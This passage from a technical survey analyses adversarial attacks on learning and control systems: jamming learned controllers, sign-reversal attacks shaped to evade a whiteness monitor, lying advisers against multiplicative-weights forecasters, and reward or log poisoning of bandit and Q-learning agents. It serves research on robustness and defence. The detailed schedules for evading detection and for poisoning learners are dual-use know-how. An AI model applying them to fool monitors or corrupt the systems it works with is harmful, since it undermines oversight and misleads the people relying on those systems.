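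The bound is useful as a floor that a designer can calculate before any experiment, but it is not a safe estimate of how much jamming a machine withstands. It uses the average $V_0$ over 100 starts, so a run that begins further from balance could crash after fewer jams. It also assumes that every successful update reduces $V$, which may not hold for learned controllers. One of the cart's learned controllers dropped the pole in 31% of runs without any attack, so the assumption must have failed there.

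Haroon and colleagues also derive a version of the block result, showing that one unbroken block gives the highest upper limit on $V$ among all schedules with the same number of jams. This is weaker than the theorem for classical estimators, since a schedule with a smaller upper limit may still do more damage.

### The learned attacker against simple rules

The experiments compare three attackers. The periodic rule jams for four ticks at every other decision. The greedy rule predicts whether $V$ would rise over the next tick if the old command stayed in force, and if so jams for the full eight ticks. The third is a neural network trained to decide at each opportunity whether to jam and for how long.

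The table shows the average number of seconds of jamming in the runs that ended in a crash. Percentages are crash rates, included only where the reported rate is below 100%. "Frequent" and "sparse" refer to the learned controllers rewarded least and most for updating rarely.

| Machine and controller | Periodic | Greedy | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, linear | 1.40 (3%) | 1.08 (87%) | 1.14 |
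| Pendulum, learned, frequent | 1.55 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Pendulum, learned, sparse | 2.57 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Cart, linear | no crashes | 0.89 (95%) | 0.88 |
| Cart, learned, frequent | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Cart, learned, sparse | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Quadrotor, linear | 1.99 | 2.07 (58%) | 0.76 |
| Quadrotor, learned, frequent | 0.60 | 1.56 | 1.07 |
| Quadrotor, learned, sparse | 0.92 | 1.83 | 0.65 |

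The learned attacker crashed every controller in every run. The greedy rule failed to crash the quadrotor's linear controller in 42% of runs, and the periodic rule failed to crash the pendulum's in 97% of runs.

On the pendulum, the greedy rule did as well as the learned attacker against all three learned controllers, causing a crash in every run with about the same amount of jamming. The pendulum's state is just an angle and a speed, so a jam that increases its distance from balance now also tends to be right in the long run, and the best plan is to jam until it falls. Against the linear controller, however, the greedy rule failed to cause a crash in 13% of runs.

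The quadrotor is different because it can crash by tilting too far, drifting sideways, or leaving its height range. Against the linear controller, a single block of 80 ticks caused a crash in only 91% of runs. The learned attacker waited about one tick, split its jams into 1.8 blocks on average, and needed no more than 31 ticks in 95% of runs. A single block is therefore not always best when the victim is more complicated than the theory assumes.

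The sparse cart controller shows how timing can help an attacker. In one run, the learned attacker did nothing for about 0.24 seconds while the pole drifted under the controller's own command. It then jammed continuously and brought the pole down at 0.56 seconds. The greedy rule jammed from the start and took 0.64 seconds to bring the pole down. A controller with infrequent updates gives an attacker such openings, although the pendulum fell no faster under its learned controllers than under its linear one.

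The learned attacker isn't optimal either. Against the quadrotor's frequent controller, the periodic rule used little more than half as much jamming as the learned attacker, because its timing happened to match the controller's updates. Haroon and colleagues attribute the learned attacker's inefficiency to their training objective, which rewards any small drift and so encourages pointless jamming near balance.

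An attacker doesn't need perfect information to achieve these results. When the researchers hid the quadrotor's speeds from the attacker, or added noise larger than the typical starting values, a retrained attacker still crashed the sparse controller every time, with 0.47 to 0.68 seconds of jamming.

### A cost that rises with recent jamming

During training, the attacker pays a penalty at every decision:

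$$w_a\left(\frac{\bar\tau}{\tau_{\max}}\right)^2 ,$$

where $\bar\tau$ is a running average of recent jam lengths, $\tau_{\max}$ is the longest possible jam and $w_a$ sets the price. Each new decision contributes a fifth of the average. With $w_a=10$, the penalty is 0.4 after one full-length jam, 1.3 after two in a row and 2.4 after three, and it approaches 10 under constant jamming. A pause brings it down again. This is a rising per-attack cost, so an exact solution by dynamic programming would have to include the running average in the state.

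The penalty rises with consecutive jams, which discourages jamming in one continuous block. On the pendulum, the attacker still jammed almost continuously at every penalty setting from 0.01 to 10, since a pause would have let the controller recover. On the cart, at the highest setting, it jammed for only 52% to 80% of the time before a crash when it faced learned controllers.

The size of the attacker's reward for a crash also matters. The controllers were trained with a crash penalty of 1,000. Haroon and colleagues found that an equal reward for the attacker would far outweigh the deduction for jamming, so they used 100. Even then, the reward was much larger than the total deduction for the jamming needed to cause a crash, so these experiments don't show how large the deduction would have to be before an attacker should give up. The scores in the table count every second of jamming equally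 and leave out the penalty.

### A radio user that learns to avoid jams

A learned victim may also change its behaviour in response to an attack. An early example is in *Adversarial Jamming Attacks and Defense Strategies via Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2020), where the victim is a radio user that chooses one of 16 channels in each time slot. Only two channels work at any time, and they change in a regular but imperfect pattern, which the victim has learned from experience. Without an attack, it picks a working channel about 95% of the time, or more than 85% if it keeps trying random channels in a tenth of the slots.

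The attacker is a second learning agent that jams one channel per slot, guessing which one the victim will use. With no limit on jamming, it usually held the victim's accuracy to around 10%. To save power, Wang and colleagues let it jam only when its confidence in its best guess passed a threshold, and they capped the number of jams in every 1,000 slots. The threshold adjusted to the confidence levels of the previous 1,000 slots.

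With at most 30% of slots jammed, the victim's accuracy was 34.6%, and a larger budget lowered it only slightly more. Each burst of jamming lasted fewer than ten slots, most often just one. The block result doesn't apply here because error doesn't build up between transmissions as it does in an estimator.

The adjustable threshold usually left some jams unused. Lowering it made the attacker jam more often, but the victim's accuracy rose because the extra jams were mostly unnecessary and made the attacker's pattern easier for the victim to learn.

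A victim that keeps learning will eventually change how it chooses channels if the attack is constant, which makes later attacks harder. The attacker therefore also had to pause after at most 2,000 slots, let the victim return to its earlier way of choosing them, and retrain for 200 slots before attacking again.

### When the schedule must not leave a pattern

A monitor may detect an attacker from the pattern of its attacks as well as their number. *When Stealth Requires Memory* (ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) studies this for a classical remote estimator. The attacker in this paper alters messages instead of blocking them, and its budget is the fraction of messages it may alter.

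Each message contains an innovation, the difference between a measurement and the value that the Kalman filter predicted. The attacker reverses the innovation's sign without changing its size, so a monitor that checks only for unusually large values does not detect the attack. Each reversal adds an error to the remote estimate. The error is proportional to the innovation and fades over time.

If the signs are random regardless of the sizes, the average damage depends only on how large the altered innovations are. The best schedule then uses a threshold, altering a message when its innovation is among the largest. The past doesn't matter because, unlike jams, these attacks don't add to one another's effect.

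The optimal attack can change if the monitor tests for whiteness, which means checking that successive innovations are uncorrelated, as they are in a correctly tuned filter. With Gaussian noise, each innovation is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others. Reversing some of the signs is therefore undetectable, and the simple threshold remains optimal. But real noise often includes occasional large shocks. The signs of neighbouring innovations may then be related in a way that depends on their sizes, with these relations cancelling out on average. Reversing one of two neighbours upsets this cancellation, while reversing both leaves their product unchanged.

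Only pairs with exactly one altered message therefore reveal the attack. Ten isolated attacks create 20 such pairs, whereas two runs of five create only 4. The simple threshold does badly here because large innovations tend to come singly. When the limit on the correlation is strict enough, the best schedule must depend on recent innovations and whether the attacker has just attacked. Ud Din and colleagues prove that any optimal schedule has this form, but their proof doesn't construct one.

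Their practical version uses two thresholds. The attacker starts a run when an innovation exceeds the higher threshold and continues while the following innovations exceed the lower one, up to a maximum length. Across the budgets they tested in simulation, with noise that included large shocks, this rule kept 80% to 96% of the damage and made the whiteness monitor 2.3 to 71 times less likely to raise an alarm.

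The two rules differed most at a budget of 2% of messages. The monitor detected the simple threshold rule every time but detected the two-threshold rule only 1.4% of the time, barely above its 1% false-alarm rate. Adding random noise to the simple threshold also hid the attack, but reduced the damage by 92%.

Memory makes it harder for the attacker to stay within its budget. The attacker sets its thresholds from a record of normal messages, and long runs make that record less informative. With 250 messages on record and a target of altering 2% of messages, the attacker altered 17.7% with runs of up to 50 and 3.2% with runs of up to 4.

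ud din and colleagues also tried the rule on recorded data from a heavy truck. It cut the correlation between neighbouring messages by a factor of 1.3 to 4.4 and kept at least 88% of the altered innovations' total energy, their measure of damage. The recordings were too short to show how often a monitor would have caught either rule. The theory also assumes that the remote estimate never influences the machine, so it doesn't cover a controller that acts on the altered messages.

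## Misleading a forecaster that weights advisers by their record

A forecaster cannot hide anything from an adviser who knows its rules, but it can stop using that adviser's predictions. Rating sites and sensor networks often combine many sources and weight each by its record. The usual method is multiplicative weights. Every adviser has a weight, the forecast is the weighted average of their predictions, and after each round the forecaster multiplies the weight of every adviser who was wrong by a penalty factor $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1.

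Suppose one of two advisers is malicious and attacks by lying. A lie carries no direct penalty, but it can reduce the adviser's influence on the forecaster. Poisoning rewards or labels corrupts the record itself, whereas here the record stays accurate and the forecaster uses it to weight the adviser's later advice.

In the standard model, each round has an outcome of 0 or 1. The honest adviser is right with probability $\mu$, independently each time. The malicious one knows the outcome, $\mu$ and the forecaster's rule. Both weights start at 1. If the liar has erred $m$ times and the honest adviser $h$ times, their weights are $\epsilon^m$ and $\epsilon^h$, so the liar's share of the total weight is

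$$\rho=\frac{\epsilon^m}{\epsilon^m+\epsilon^h}=\frac{1}{1+(1/\epsilon)^{m-h}} .$$

With a penalty factor of one half, the lying adviser's share of the weight starts at 1/2. One lie while the honest adviser is right lowers it to 1/3, a second to 1/5 and a third to 1/9. Under absolute loss, the distance between forecast and outcome, these lies do damage of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/5, each equal to the share before the lie. The total damage from any number of such lies is at most about 1.26.

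When the honest adviser errs and the attacker tells the truth, the attacker's share of the weight rises, from 1/2 to 2/3 the first time and to 4/5 the second. The share doesn't change when both are right or both are wrong.

| | Honest adviser right | Honest adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious adviser lies | loss $\rho$, share falls | loss 1, share unchanged |
| Malicious adviser tells the truth | loss 0, share unchanged | loss $1-\rho$, share rises |

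In either column, lying does exactly $\rho$ more damage than telling the truth and leaves the liar with one more error on its record. A lie therefore always lowers the liar's credibility by one step in the sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/5 and so on. The value of a step depends on the liar's present share and the number of rounds remaining.

### When lying every time is optimal

Truong and Kiyavash (2013), in *Optimal adversarial strategies in learning with expert advice*, proved that under logarithmic loss the best schedule is to lie at every step, which they call the greedy schedule. Logarithmic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Truong (2018), in *Learning from Expert Advice Framework*, states the result for any number of honest advisers.

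The liar does the most damage by lying in every round. Under logarithmic loss, the forecaster multiplies each adviser's weight by the probability that adviser gave to what happened. The probability the forecaster gave to what happened is the new total weight divided by the old one. When these ratios are multiplied over all rounds, the intermediate totals cancel, so the total loss is the logarithm of the ratio of the starting total weight to the final total weight. Each lie shrinks the liar's final weight by the same factor whenever it happens, which increases the total loss.

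For example, suppose there are two advisers, each gives probability 0.9 to the outcome it names, and the honest one is right twice. If the other lies twice, the weights become 0.81 and 0.01, and the total loss is ln(2/0.82) = 0.89. If it lies once and tells the truth once, in either order, the total loss is 0.80. If it tells the truth twice, the total loss is 0.21.

By the same formula, the final total can't fall below the honest adviser's own weight, so the liar can make the forecaster's loss at most ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than it would be from following the honest adviser alone. The greedy rule is optimal here, but the attack still does little damage.

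Truong and Kiyavash also give a condition on the loss function that guarantees that always lying is optimal. In their experiments, always lying was optimal for squared loss too, which doesn't meet the condition. For absolute loss, the experiments suggested that the best strategy is to tell the truth when the share is below a threshold and lie above it.

### Lies planned in advance

Under absolute loss, the order of lies matters. Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert*, first consider an attacker who must decide before the first round whether to lie in each of the $N$ rounds. Finding the best of the $2^N$ plans appears hard, but they prove that always lying comes within a factor of $1+O(\sqrt{\ln N/N})$ of the best plan, so the relative gap shrinks to zero as $N$ grows.

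Their proof divides a plan into blocks of lies and blocks of truths, bounds the loss in each block by a logarithm, and sums the bounds, so that most terms cancel. The cancellation is easiest to follow on the ladder. If we count only the damage beyond the honest adviser's own errors, the liar gains $\rho$ whenever it moves down a step and loses $\rho$ whenever it moves up, where $\rho$ is the value before the move. Falling from 1/2 to 1/3 gains 1/2 and climbing back loses 1/3, for a net gain of 1/6 per round trip.

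An attacker who can't react to the honest adviser's errors gets few of these profits. The attacker's position on the ladder moves at random, and neighbouring shares hardly differ far from the middle. The profits total at most order $\sqrt{N\ln N}$, while the honest adviser's errors alone cause an expected loss of $(1-\mu)N$.

The forecaster loses almost as much to an adviser who always lies as to one who lies cleverly, because both losses consist almost entirely of the honest adviser's mistakes. With a penalty factor of one half, the adviser who always lies adds at most 1.26 to the loss, even over a million rounds. Etesami and colleagues conclude from the similar losses that the forecaster is not very robust, but the theorem supports a more favorable reading.

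For a finite game they propose a better plan, the ratio policy. In the first half the attacker mixes lies and truths so that it errs as often as the honest adviser, for instance three lies and then seven truths if $\mu=0.7$, which keeps its share of the weight near the middle. In the second half it always lies. In simulations with a penalty factor of $1/e$, the ratio policy did more damage than always lying in long games. They also computed the optimum for even numbers of rounds from 10 to 26. The ratio policy came very close to it and sometimes matched it, for example at 10, 14 and 16 rounds.

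### When an adaptive liar tells the truth

An attacker who sees each result before choosing again can do considerably better. Let $V_k(\rho)$ be the most expected loss it can still cause from round $k$ onwards, and write $\rho^-$ and $\rho^+$ for the next share down and up. Then

$$V_k(\rho)=\max\begin{cases}1-\mu+\mu\rho+\mu V_{k+1}(\rho^-)+(1-\mu)V_{k+1}(\rho) & \text{(lie)}\\ (1-\mu)(1-\rho)+(1-\mu)V_{k+1}(\rho^+)+\mu V_{k+1}(\rho) & \text{(truth)}\end{cases}$$

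The usual recursion applies, with the share replacing the remaining budget. The number of histories doubles every round, but the share depends only on the difference $m-h$, so after $k$ rounds it can take at most $2k+1$ values. Etesami and colleagues use this to show that the optimum can be computed in $O(N^3)$ steps. This bound is loose, because the table has only about $N^2$ entries and each needs one comparison.

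For $\mu=0.7$ and a penalty factor of one half, the recursion gives a simple schedule:

| Liar's share | Optimal choice |
|---|---|
| 1/2 or more | always lie |
| 1/3 | tell the truth, except in the last six rounds |
| 1/5 or 1/9 | tell the truth, except in the last five rounds |
| 1/17 or less | tell the truth, except in the last four rounds |

The liar starts by lying. Once the honest adviser exposes it, it tells the truth until the honest adviser errs, which restores the liar's share of the weight to 1/2, and then it lies again. Near the end, credibility is no longer useful, so the liar uses up what remains by lying. In this model, the optimal strategy always includes an attack, because a lie in the last round does damage and has no later consequences for the liar.

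Truong found the same pattern in a simulation of 18 rounds with $\mu=0.7$, where the threshold fell as the end approached.

How much is this worth? The next table gives the expected loss over 100 rounds, again for $\mu=0.7$ and a factor of one half.

| Malicious adviser | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| none, only the honest adviser | 30.0 |
| lies every round | 31.3 |
| lies at share 1/2, tells the truth at share 1/3 | 33.8 |
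| optimal adaptive schedule | 34.4 |

The two-share rule in the third row comes from *Malicious Experts Versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020). It achieves 86% of the possible extra damage, and most of the rest would come from the burst of lies at the end. Always lying achieves 29%. In the simulations by Etesami and colleagues, too, the adaptive optimum pulled further ahead of both fixed plans as the number of rounds grew.

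Truong proved that a threshold policy is optimal for an attacker who discounts the future, meaning that damage one round later counts only $\beta$ times as much. The proof covers $\beta$ below $1/e$, about 0.37, with a penalty factor of $1/e$. Throughout that range, Truong's formula for the threshold in an endless game gives a negative number, so the policy amounts to always lying. With $\mu=0.7$, the threshold rises above zero only when $\beta$ passes about 0.81, and it approaches a share of 1/2 as $\beta$ approaches 1.

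The attacker's best strategy also depends on what it knows. Etesami and colleagues show that if the attacker knows nothing about the outcomes, which may follow any sequence, its best strategy against the worst case is to toss a coin every round.

### Many honest advisers

Rebuilding trust is harder when there are several honest advisers. Truong studied a large crowd of equally accurate advisers by replacing it with a single adviser that behaves like the crowd's average, and proved that always lying is optimal in this simplified system. As the crowd grows, the damage from always lying approaches the true optimum.

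The crowd's weight shifts towards whichever members happened to be right, so a lone adviser that errs as often as the average member loses its share. With $\mu=0.5$ and weights halved after each error, an adviser that errs every other round loses half its weight every two rounds, while the crowd's total weight falls by a quarter per round, or 44% in two. To keep its share, the adviser must err only about 42% of the time, compared with the crowd's 50%, and at that rate its advice would improve the forecast.

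Etesami and colleagues simulated four honest advisers against one liar. When all four had an accuracy of 0.5, the loss was almost the same as with one honest adviser holding their combined weight. When their accuracies ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, the single adviser approximated the loss less closely. These results are averages over only 100 plays.

### Milder penalties as a defence

Bayraktar and colleagues prove that an adaptive liar can hold the forecaster's long-run average loss per round strictly above $1-\mu$, the honest adviser's error rate, but no higher than $1-\mu^2$. For $\mu=0.7$, the loss is above 0.30 and at most 0.51.

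The ladder narrows this down. Every lasting profit comes from round trips, and the most profitable trip is the one between the shares with the widest gap. From equal starting weights, the best long-run average is therefore

$$1-\mu+\mu(1-\mu)\,\frac{1-\epsilon}{2(1+\epsilon)} .$$

With $\mu=0.7$ this is 0.335 for a penalty factor of 0.5, 0.386 for a severe factor of 0.1, and 0.306 for a mild factor of 0.9. Severe penalties help the adaptive liar, because a single error by the honest adviser restores the liar's influence. But under mild penalties, a liar who never stops loses influence more slowly. At a factor of 0.9, such a liar adds nearly 7 to the total loss before it is ignored, compared with 1.26 at 0.5.

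Bayraktar and colleagues propose starting with a severe penalty and making it milder over time. In round $t$ the penalty factor is $e^{-\eta_t}$ with $\eta_t=\sqrt{8\ln 2/t}$, which is 0.09 in the first round, 0.79 in round 100 and 0.98 in round 10,000. They prove that the average loss then returns to $1-\mu$ whatever the liar does, and that the total excess over $N$ rounds is at most about $1.18\sqrt N+0.3$. Over 10,000 rounds this bound is 118, compared with an excess of 351 when the optimal liar faces a fixed factor of one half. Over 100 rounds the bound is 12, compared with 4.4 for the fixed factor, so the bound is lower than the fixed factor's excess only in games of more than about a thousand rounds.

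The guarantee rests on a general theorem about forecasters that apply the current penalty to each adviser's whole record, so the penalty for old errors falls over time too. The update rule printed in the paper instead keeps each error at the penalty of its own round, which an attacker can exploit. Suppose the dishonest adviser tells the truth for the first 49% of a long game, while the honest adviser's errors are penalized heavily, and lies for the rest, while its own errors are penalized lightly. With $\mu=0.7$, its share of the weight stays near 1 almost to the end, and the average loss is about 0.51, the worst value in the original range. A defender who adopts this method should recompute the weights from the full record each round.

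An attacker can also corrupt the scores instead of the advice. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) gives the attacker a total budget for altering the losses that the forecaster observes. In *Tight Bounds for Online Learning with Adversarially Corrupted Experts*, Sima, Papagiannis and colleagues (2026) give the attacker a budget of $C$, unknown to the forecaster, for each of $K$ advisers, one of whom is perfect. Any rule that adjusts its penalty rate smoothly in response to the observed scores, and applies to each error the rate from the round in which it occurred, can suffer a loss of order $C^\beta$ for any $\beta$ between 1 and 3/2. A forecaster that guesses $C$, and restarts with a doubled guess when the guess proves too low, keeps the loss to about $C\log K$, apart from logarithmic factors. No forecaster can do better than order $C\log K$.

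### An adversary who can corrupt one adviser at a time

In the models above, the forecaster follows a fixed rule. In *Prediction against a limited adversary*, Bayraktar, Ekren and Zhang (2020) let the forecaster choose its best reply to the adversary. Each round, the adversary picks any one adviser and decides whether that adviser will be right or wrong, and the forecaster picks one adviser to follow. Both know how accurate the advisers are when the adversary leaves them alone, and neither sees the other's choice beforehand.

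A natural strategy for the adversary is to make all advisers equally accurate on average, so that the forecaster gains nothing by choosing among them. With two advisers of accuracy 0.75 and 0.25, the adversary can make the better one wrong in a third of the rounds, make the worse one right in another third, and leave the remaining third alone, which brings both to 0.5. Such a balance is always possible with two advisers, but not with four of accuracy 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, because changing one adviser at a time has too little effect.

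Even then, an adversary that concentrates on two advisers can make the forecaster's regret, the amount by which it trails the best adviser, grow at least in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. But the forecaster comes out ahead if the measure also gives it some credit for beating the average adviser. When balance is impossible, the gap between the best and the worst adviser never falls below some minimum, although several advisers may tie for best. By following one of the best in each round, the forecaster builds a lead over the average that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, which outweighs the regret.

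A balanced strategy isn't always the adversary's best plan either. If one of three advisers is always wrong and the other two are always right, the only balanced strategy is to correct the bad adviser every round, which does no damage. Making one of the two good advisers wrong, chosen at random, does more damage because the forecaster can't tell which of them to avoid.

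## Corrupting the data of a system while it learns

The forecaster in the last section learned from an accurate record of its advisers' errors. An attacker who can alter such a record can mislead a victim more directly. The simplest victim of this attack is a bandit algorithm.

A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among several options, such as articles to show on a news site, and sees only the reward of the option it chose, such as a click. It doesn't know the options' average rewards, so it has to divide its rounds between trying options to learn about them and using the one that looks best. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, study an attacker who sees the algorithm's choice and its reward in each round, and may change the reward before the algorithm records it. The attacker wants the algorithm to choose one inferior option, the target, in almost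 every round. The budget used is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

### Paying only when the victim tries something else

Suppose the best option gives an average reward of 1 and the target gives 0. The attacker can make the target look better either by raising its reward or by lowering its rival's. Raising the target's reward takes a very large budget, because a successful attack makes the victim choose the target nearly every time. Over a million rounds, the attacker would have to add a little more than 1 in nearly all of them. Lowering the rival's reward uses budget only when the victim tries the rival, which happens rarely in a successful attack.

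How rarely the victim tries a rival option depends on its algorithm. A common bandit algorithm, ε-greedy, tries a random option with probability $\varepsilon_t$ in round $t$ and otherwise picks the option with the highest average reward so far. Usually $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, so the expected number of random picks in $T$ rounds grows like the logarithm of $T$. With two options and $\varepsilon_t=1/t$, the victim tries the rival at random about six times in 100,000 rounds and about seven times in a million.

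Each time the victim tries the rival option, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to leave the rival's recorded average below the target's by a margin that allows for chance errors in both averages. The total reduction is roughly the gap between the two options' true averages multiplied by the number of random tries, plus a smaller term for noise, so it grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The attacker doesn't need to know the true averages or how often the victim explores. In a simulation with a gap of 0.1, the victim chose the target in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack.

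Here, the victim's exploration determines when the attacker acts. The attacker needs to corrupt the data only when the victim tries a rival to the target action, and must do so every time, so it has no reason to hold back or wait for a better moment.

Another standard algorithm, UCB, explores more systematically. It adds a bonus of $3\sigma\sqrt{\ln t/n}$ to the average of an option it has tried $n$ times, where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards, and chooses the option with the highest total. A neglected option's bonus slowly grows until the victim tries it again. To keep the victim away from a rival until round $T$, the attacker has to push the rival's average down by the gap $\Delta$ plus the bonus. Over $n$ tries that costs

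$$n\left(\Delta+3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{n}}\right)=n\Delta+3\sigma\sqrt{n\ln T}.$$

This rises with $n$, so the attacker uses the least budget by making one large change the first time the victim tries each rival, and none afterwards. With $\sigma=0.1$ and ten million rounds, that change is the gap plus about 1.2.

This attack by Jun and colleagues, which needs less corruption, requires the attacker to know $T$ in advance. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, removed that requirement by making the reduction larger each time the victim chooses a rival again. The total corruption then grows only with the square root of $\log T$. Zuo also proved that no attack on UCB can do better, apart from $\log\log T$ factors, and that an attack on ε-greedy needs total corruption at least proportional to $\log T$. The attack of Jun and colleagues on ε-greedy is therefore close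 to optimal. The two victims differ because one large change can permanently stop UCB from choosing a rival, whereas ε-greedy keeps trying every option at random regardless of past rewards.

### Rewards that follow no pattern

That attack on UCB must be able to change rewards by any amount, which is impossible when the reward is a click or a five-star rating. It also assumes that each option's average reward stays the same. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) drops both assumptions. The victim's loss in each round is between 0 and 1, the losses may follow any sequence, and the attacker must keep the altered losses in the same range. Algorithms for this setting guarantee that their regret, measured here against the best single option, grows no faster than $T^\alpha$ for some $\alpha$ below 1 (½ for Exp3). The attacker needs to know only $\alpha$.

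In the easier case, the target option's loss is always at least $\rho$ below the maximum of 1. The attacker sets the loss of every other option to 1 and leaves the target alone. Each time the victim chooses another option, its regret grows by at least $\rho$. Since the victim's algorithm guarantees regret of at most order $T^\alpha$, it makes at most order $T^\alpha/\rho$ such choices. Each one uses at most 1 unit of the attack budget, so the attacker needs a budget of at most order $T^\alpha/\rho$, and this bound is lower when the victim has a better regret guarantee.

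If the target's loss can reach 1, raising the losses of the other options may not make them look worse than the target. The attacker then has to lower the target's loss too, by a gap that can shrink as the game goes on. A wider gap steers the victim to the target sooner but requires more corruption in every round in which the victim chooses it. The best compromise requires total corruption of order $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$, or $T^{3/4}$ against Exp3.

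Ma and Zhou prove that an attacker who doesn't know the victim's algorithm needs a budget of at least order $T^\alpha$. Their attack matches this bound in the easier case but leaves a gap in the general case, although they call it optimal in the abstract without this qualification.

The experiments used two options and ran for a million rounds. The rival option's loss was always 0, and the target's was 0.5 in the easier test and 1 in the harder one. One of the attacked algorithms was ExpRb, a version of Exp3 designed to withstand an attack budget that must be set in advance.

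| Victim | Rounds on target, easier test | Total change | Rounds on target, harder test | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3, no attack | 1.5% | 0 | 0.8% | 0 |
| Exp3 | 98.5% | 14,500 | 92.4% | 114,000 |
| ExpRb, assumed budget 1,000 | 98.3% | 17,300 | 89.7% | 140,000 |
| ExpRb, assumed budget 15,800 | 89.7% | 103,000 | 66.5% | 362,000 |
| ExpRb, assumed budget 251,000 | 63.2% | 368,000 | 50.7% | 515,000 |

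Hardening makes the attacker use up to 25 times as much budget, but ExpRb's regret bound grows in proportion to the attack budget it assumes. With either of the larger assumed budgets, ExpRb no longer matches Exp3's regret. Low regret is also the wrong measure of safety against this attacker, because a victim that always chooses the target, as the attacker wants, still has low regret if the target is nearly as good as the best option.

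### Fake records planted in advance

Many bandit algorithms start from a log of earlier choices and rewards. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can add fake records to that log before the victim starts, much as a seller buys reviews. Every fake reward must lie within the valid range, and each record counts against the attacker's budget. The victim runs UCB, and the attacker wants it to choose a target arm in every live round. Because the attacker can't act after the victim starts, it must decide in advance how to divide the records between making the target look good and making the other arms look bad.

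Suppose the target's true average is close to the lowest possible reward. The attacker sets a threshold at height $\rho$ above that lowest reward, then tries to keep the target's average above the threshold and every rival's average plus bonus below it. The target's own bonus is tiny by the end. Let $K$ be the number of options and $R$ the width of the reward range.

- Fake top ratings lift the target. Genuine ratings near the bottom dilute them as the live rounds go by, so keeping the average at $\rho$ until round $T$ takes about $T\rho/R$ fake records.
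- Fake bottom ratings bring a rival's average down to the lowest reward, but its bonus remains. The bonus falls below $\rho$ only after $9\sigma^2\ln T/\rho^2$ records.

The total is therefore about

$$C(\rho)=\frac{T\rho}{R}+\frac{9\sigma^2(K-1)\ln T}{\rho^2}.$$

Promoting the target costs more as $\rho$ grows, and holding down the rivals costs less. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\rho^\ast=\left(\frac{18R\sigma^2(K-1)\ln T}{T}\right)^{1/3}.$$

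So $\rho^\ast$ shrinks like $(K\ln T/T)^{1/3}$, and the total grows like $T^{2/3}(K\ln T)^{1/3}$. At the minimum, promoting the target costs exactly twice as much as holding down all the rivals together. For ten options, a million rounds, $\sigma=0.5$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the formula gives these numbers of fake records:

| Height $\rho$ | For the target | Against the rivals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
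| 0.04 | 40,000 | 175,000 | 215,000 |
| 0.082 (best) | 82,000 | 42,000 | 124,000 |
| 0.16 | 160,000 | 11,000 | 171,000 |

Zeng and colleagues prove that no attack that wins every live round can use a smaller budget than this, to leading order, and that any attack with a budget close to this must use about two-thirds of it on the target. The advice against raising the target's reward applies to the attacker of Jun and colleagues, who would have to use more of the budget in every round on the target, whereas a planted record keeps counting after a single change.

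The growth rate holds only for a target near the bottom of the scale. If the target's true average were 0.3 above the lowest reward, the attacker would need almost no records promoting it and about 3,100 against its rivals, and the total would grow only with $K\log T$. Pushing an unpopular product therefore takes far more records than pushing a mediocre one.

In a test on film ratings, the victim chose the target film in every live round of every run, with up to a million rounds per run, although only 11 of the film's 669 ratings were favourable. Under a simpler attack that stepped in whenever the victim chose a rival, the victim still chose other films in nearly half of the million rounds. The theory assumes that the log holds only a handful of genuine records for each option and that the victim trusts all of them. A long genuine history would make the averages harder to move, but it would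 also shrink the bonuses the attacker must overcome, so its overall effect is unclear.

### Changes too small to work

In reinforcement learning, a false reward also affects the victim's value estimates for the states that lead to it. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker alter each reward by at most $\Delta$. The victim uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated future reward for each action in each state and discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step.

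If the attacker raised every reward by $\Delta$, the estimates would rise by $\Delta+\gamma\Delta+\gamma^2\Delta+\dots=\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. Zhang and colleagues prove that no attack can move them further than this in the long run, provided the victim keeps trying every action and its learning rate falls in the usual way. To make a worse action look better than one whose true value is higher by $g$, the attacker can lower one estimate and raise the other, which closes a gap of at most $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. The attack therefore fails in the long run if

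$$\Delta<\frac{(1-\gamma)\,g}{2}.$$

For an attacker who wants to impose a whole policy, $g$ is the largest such gap in any state where that policy takes a worse action. Conversely, an attack is certain to succeed if $\Delta$ exceeds $(1+\gamma)g/2$, even if it is fixed, meaning that it changes the reward for each state and action in a set way regardless of what the victim has learned.

The example is a row of five squares with a reward of 1 at the right-hand end, a penalty of 0.1 for each move, and $\gamma=0.9$. The attacker wants the victim to walk into the wall whenever it stands on the leftmost square. Attacks with $\Delta$ below 0.0069 can't succeed in the long run, and a fixed attack with $\Delta$ above 0.132 always does. The theory doesn't settle what happens between these limits, which differ by a factor of 19. In simulations, attacks with $\Delta=0.1$ worked, so the upper limit is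 cautious.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker also reads the victim's table. The version in the proofs begins with the target state farthest from the starting state, steers the victim there, makes it learn the wrong action, and then moves on to the next state. Zhang and colleagues counted the rounds in which the victim's policy differed from the one the attacker wanted. This count, which they call the attack cost, measures how long the attack takes, not how much of the budget it uses. The fixed attack took 9,430 rounds with $\Delta=0.2$ and the adaptive one took 30 with $\Delta=1$, so the difference in $\Delta$ makes the comparison unfair.

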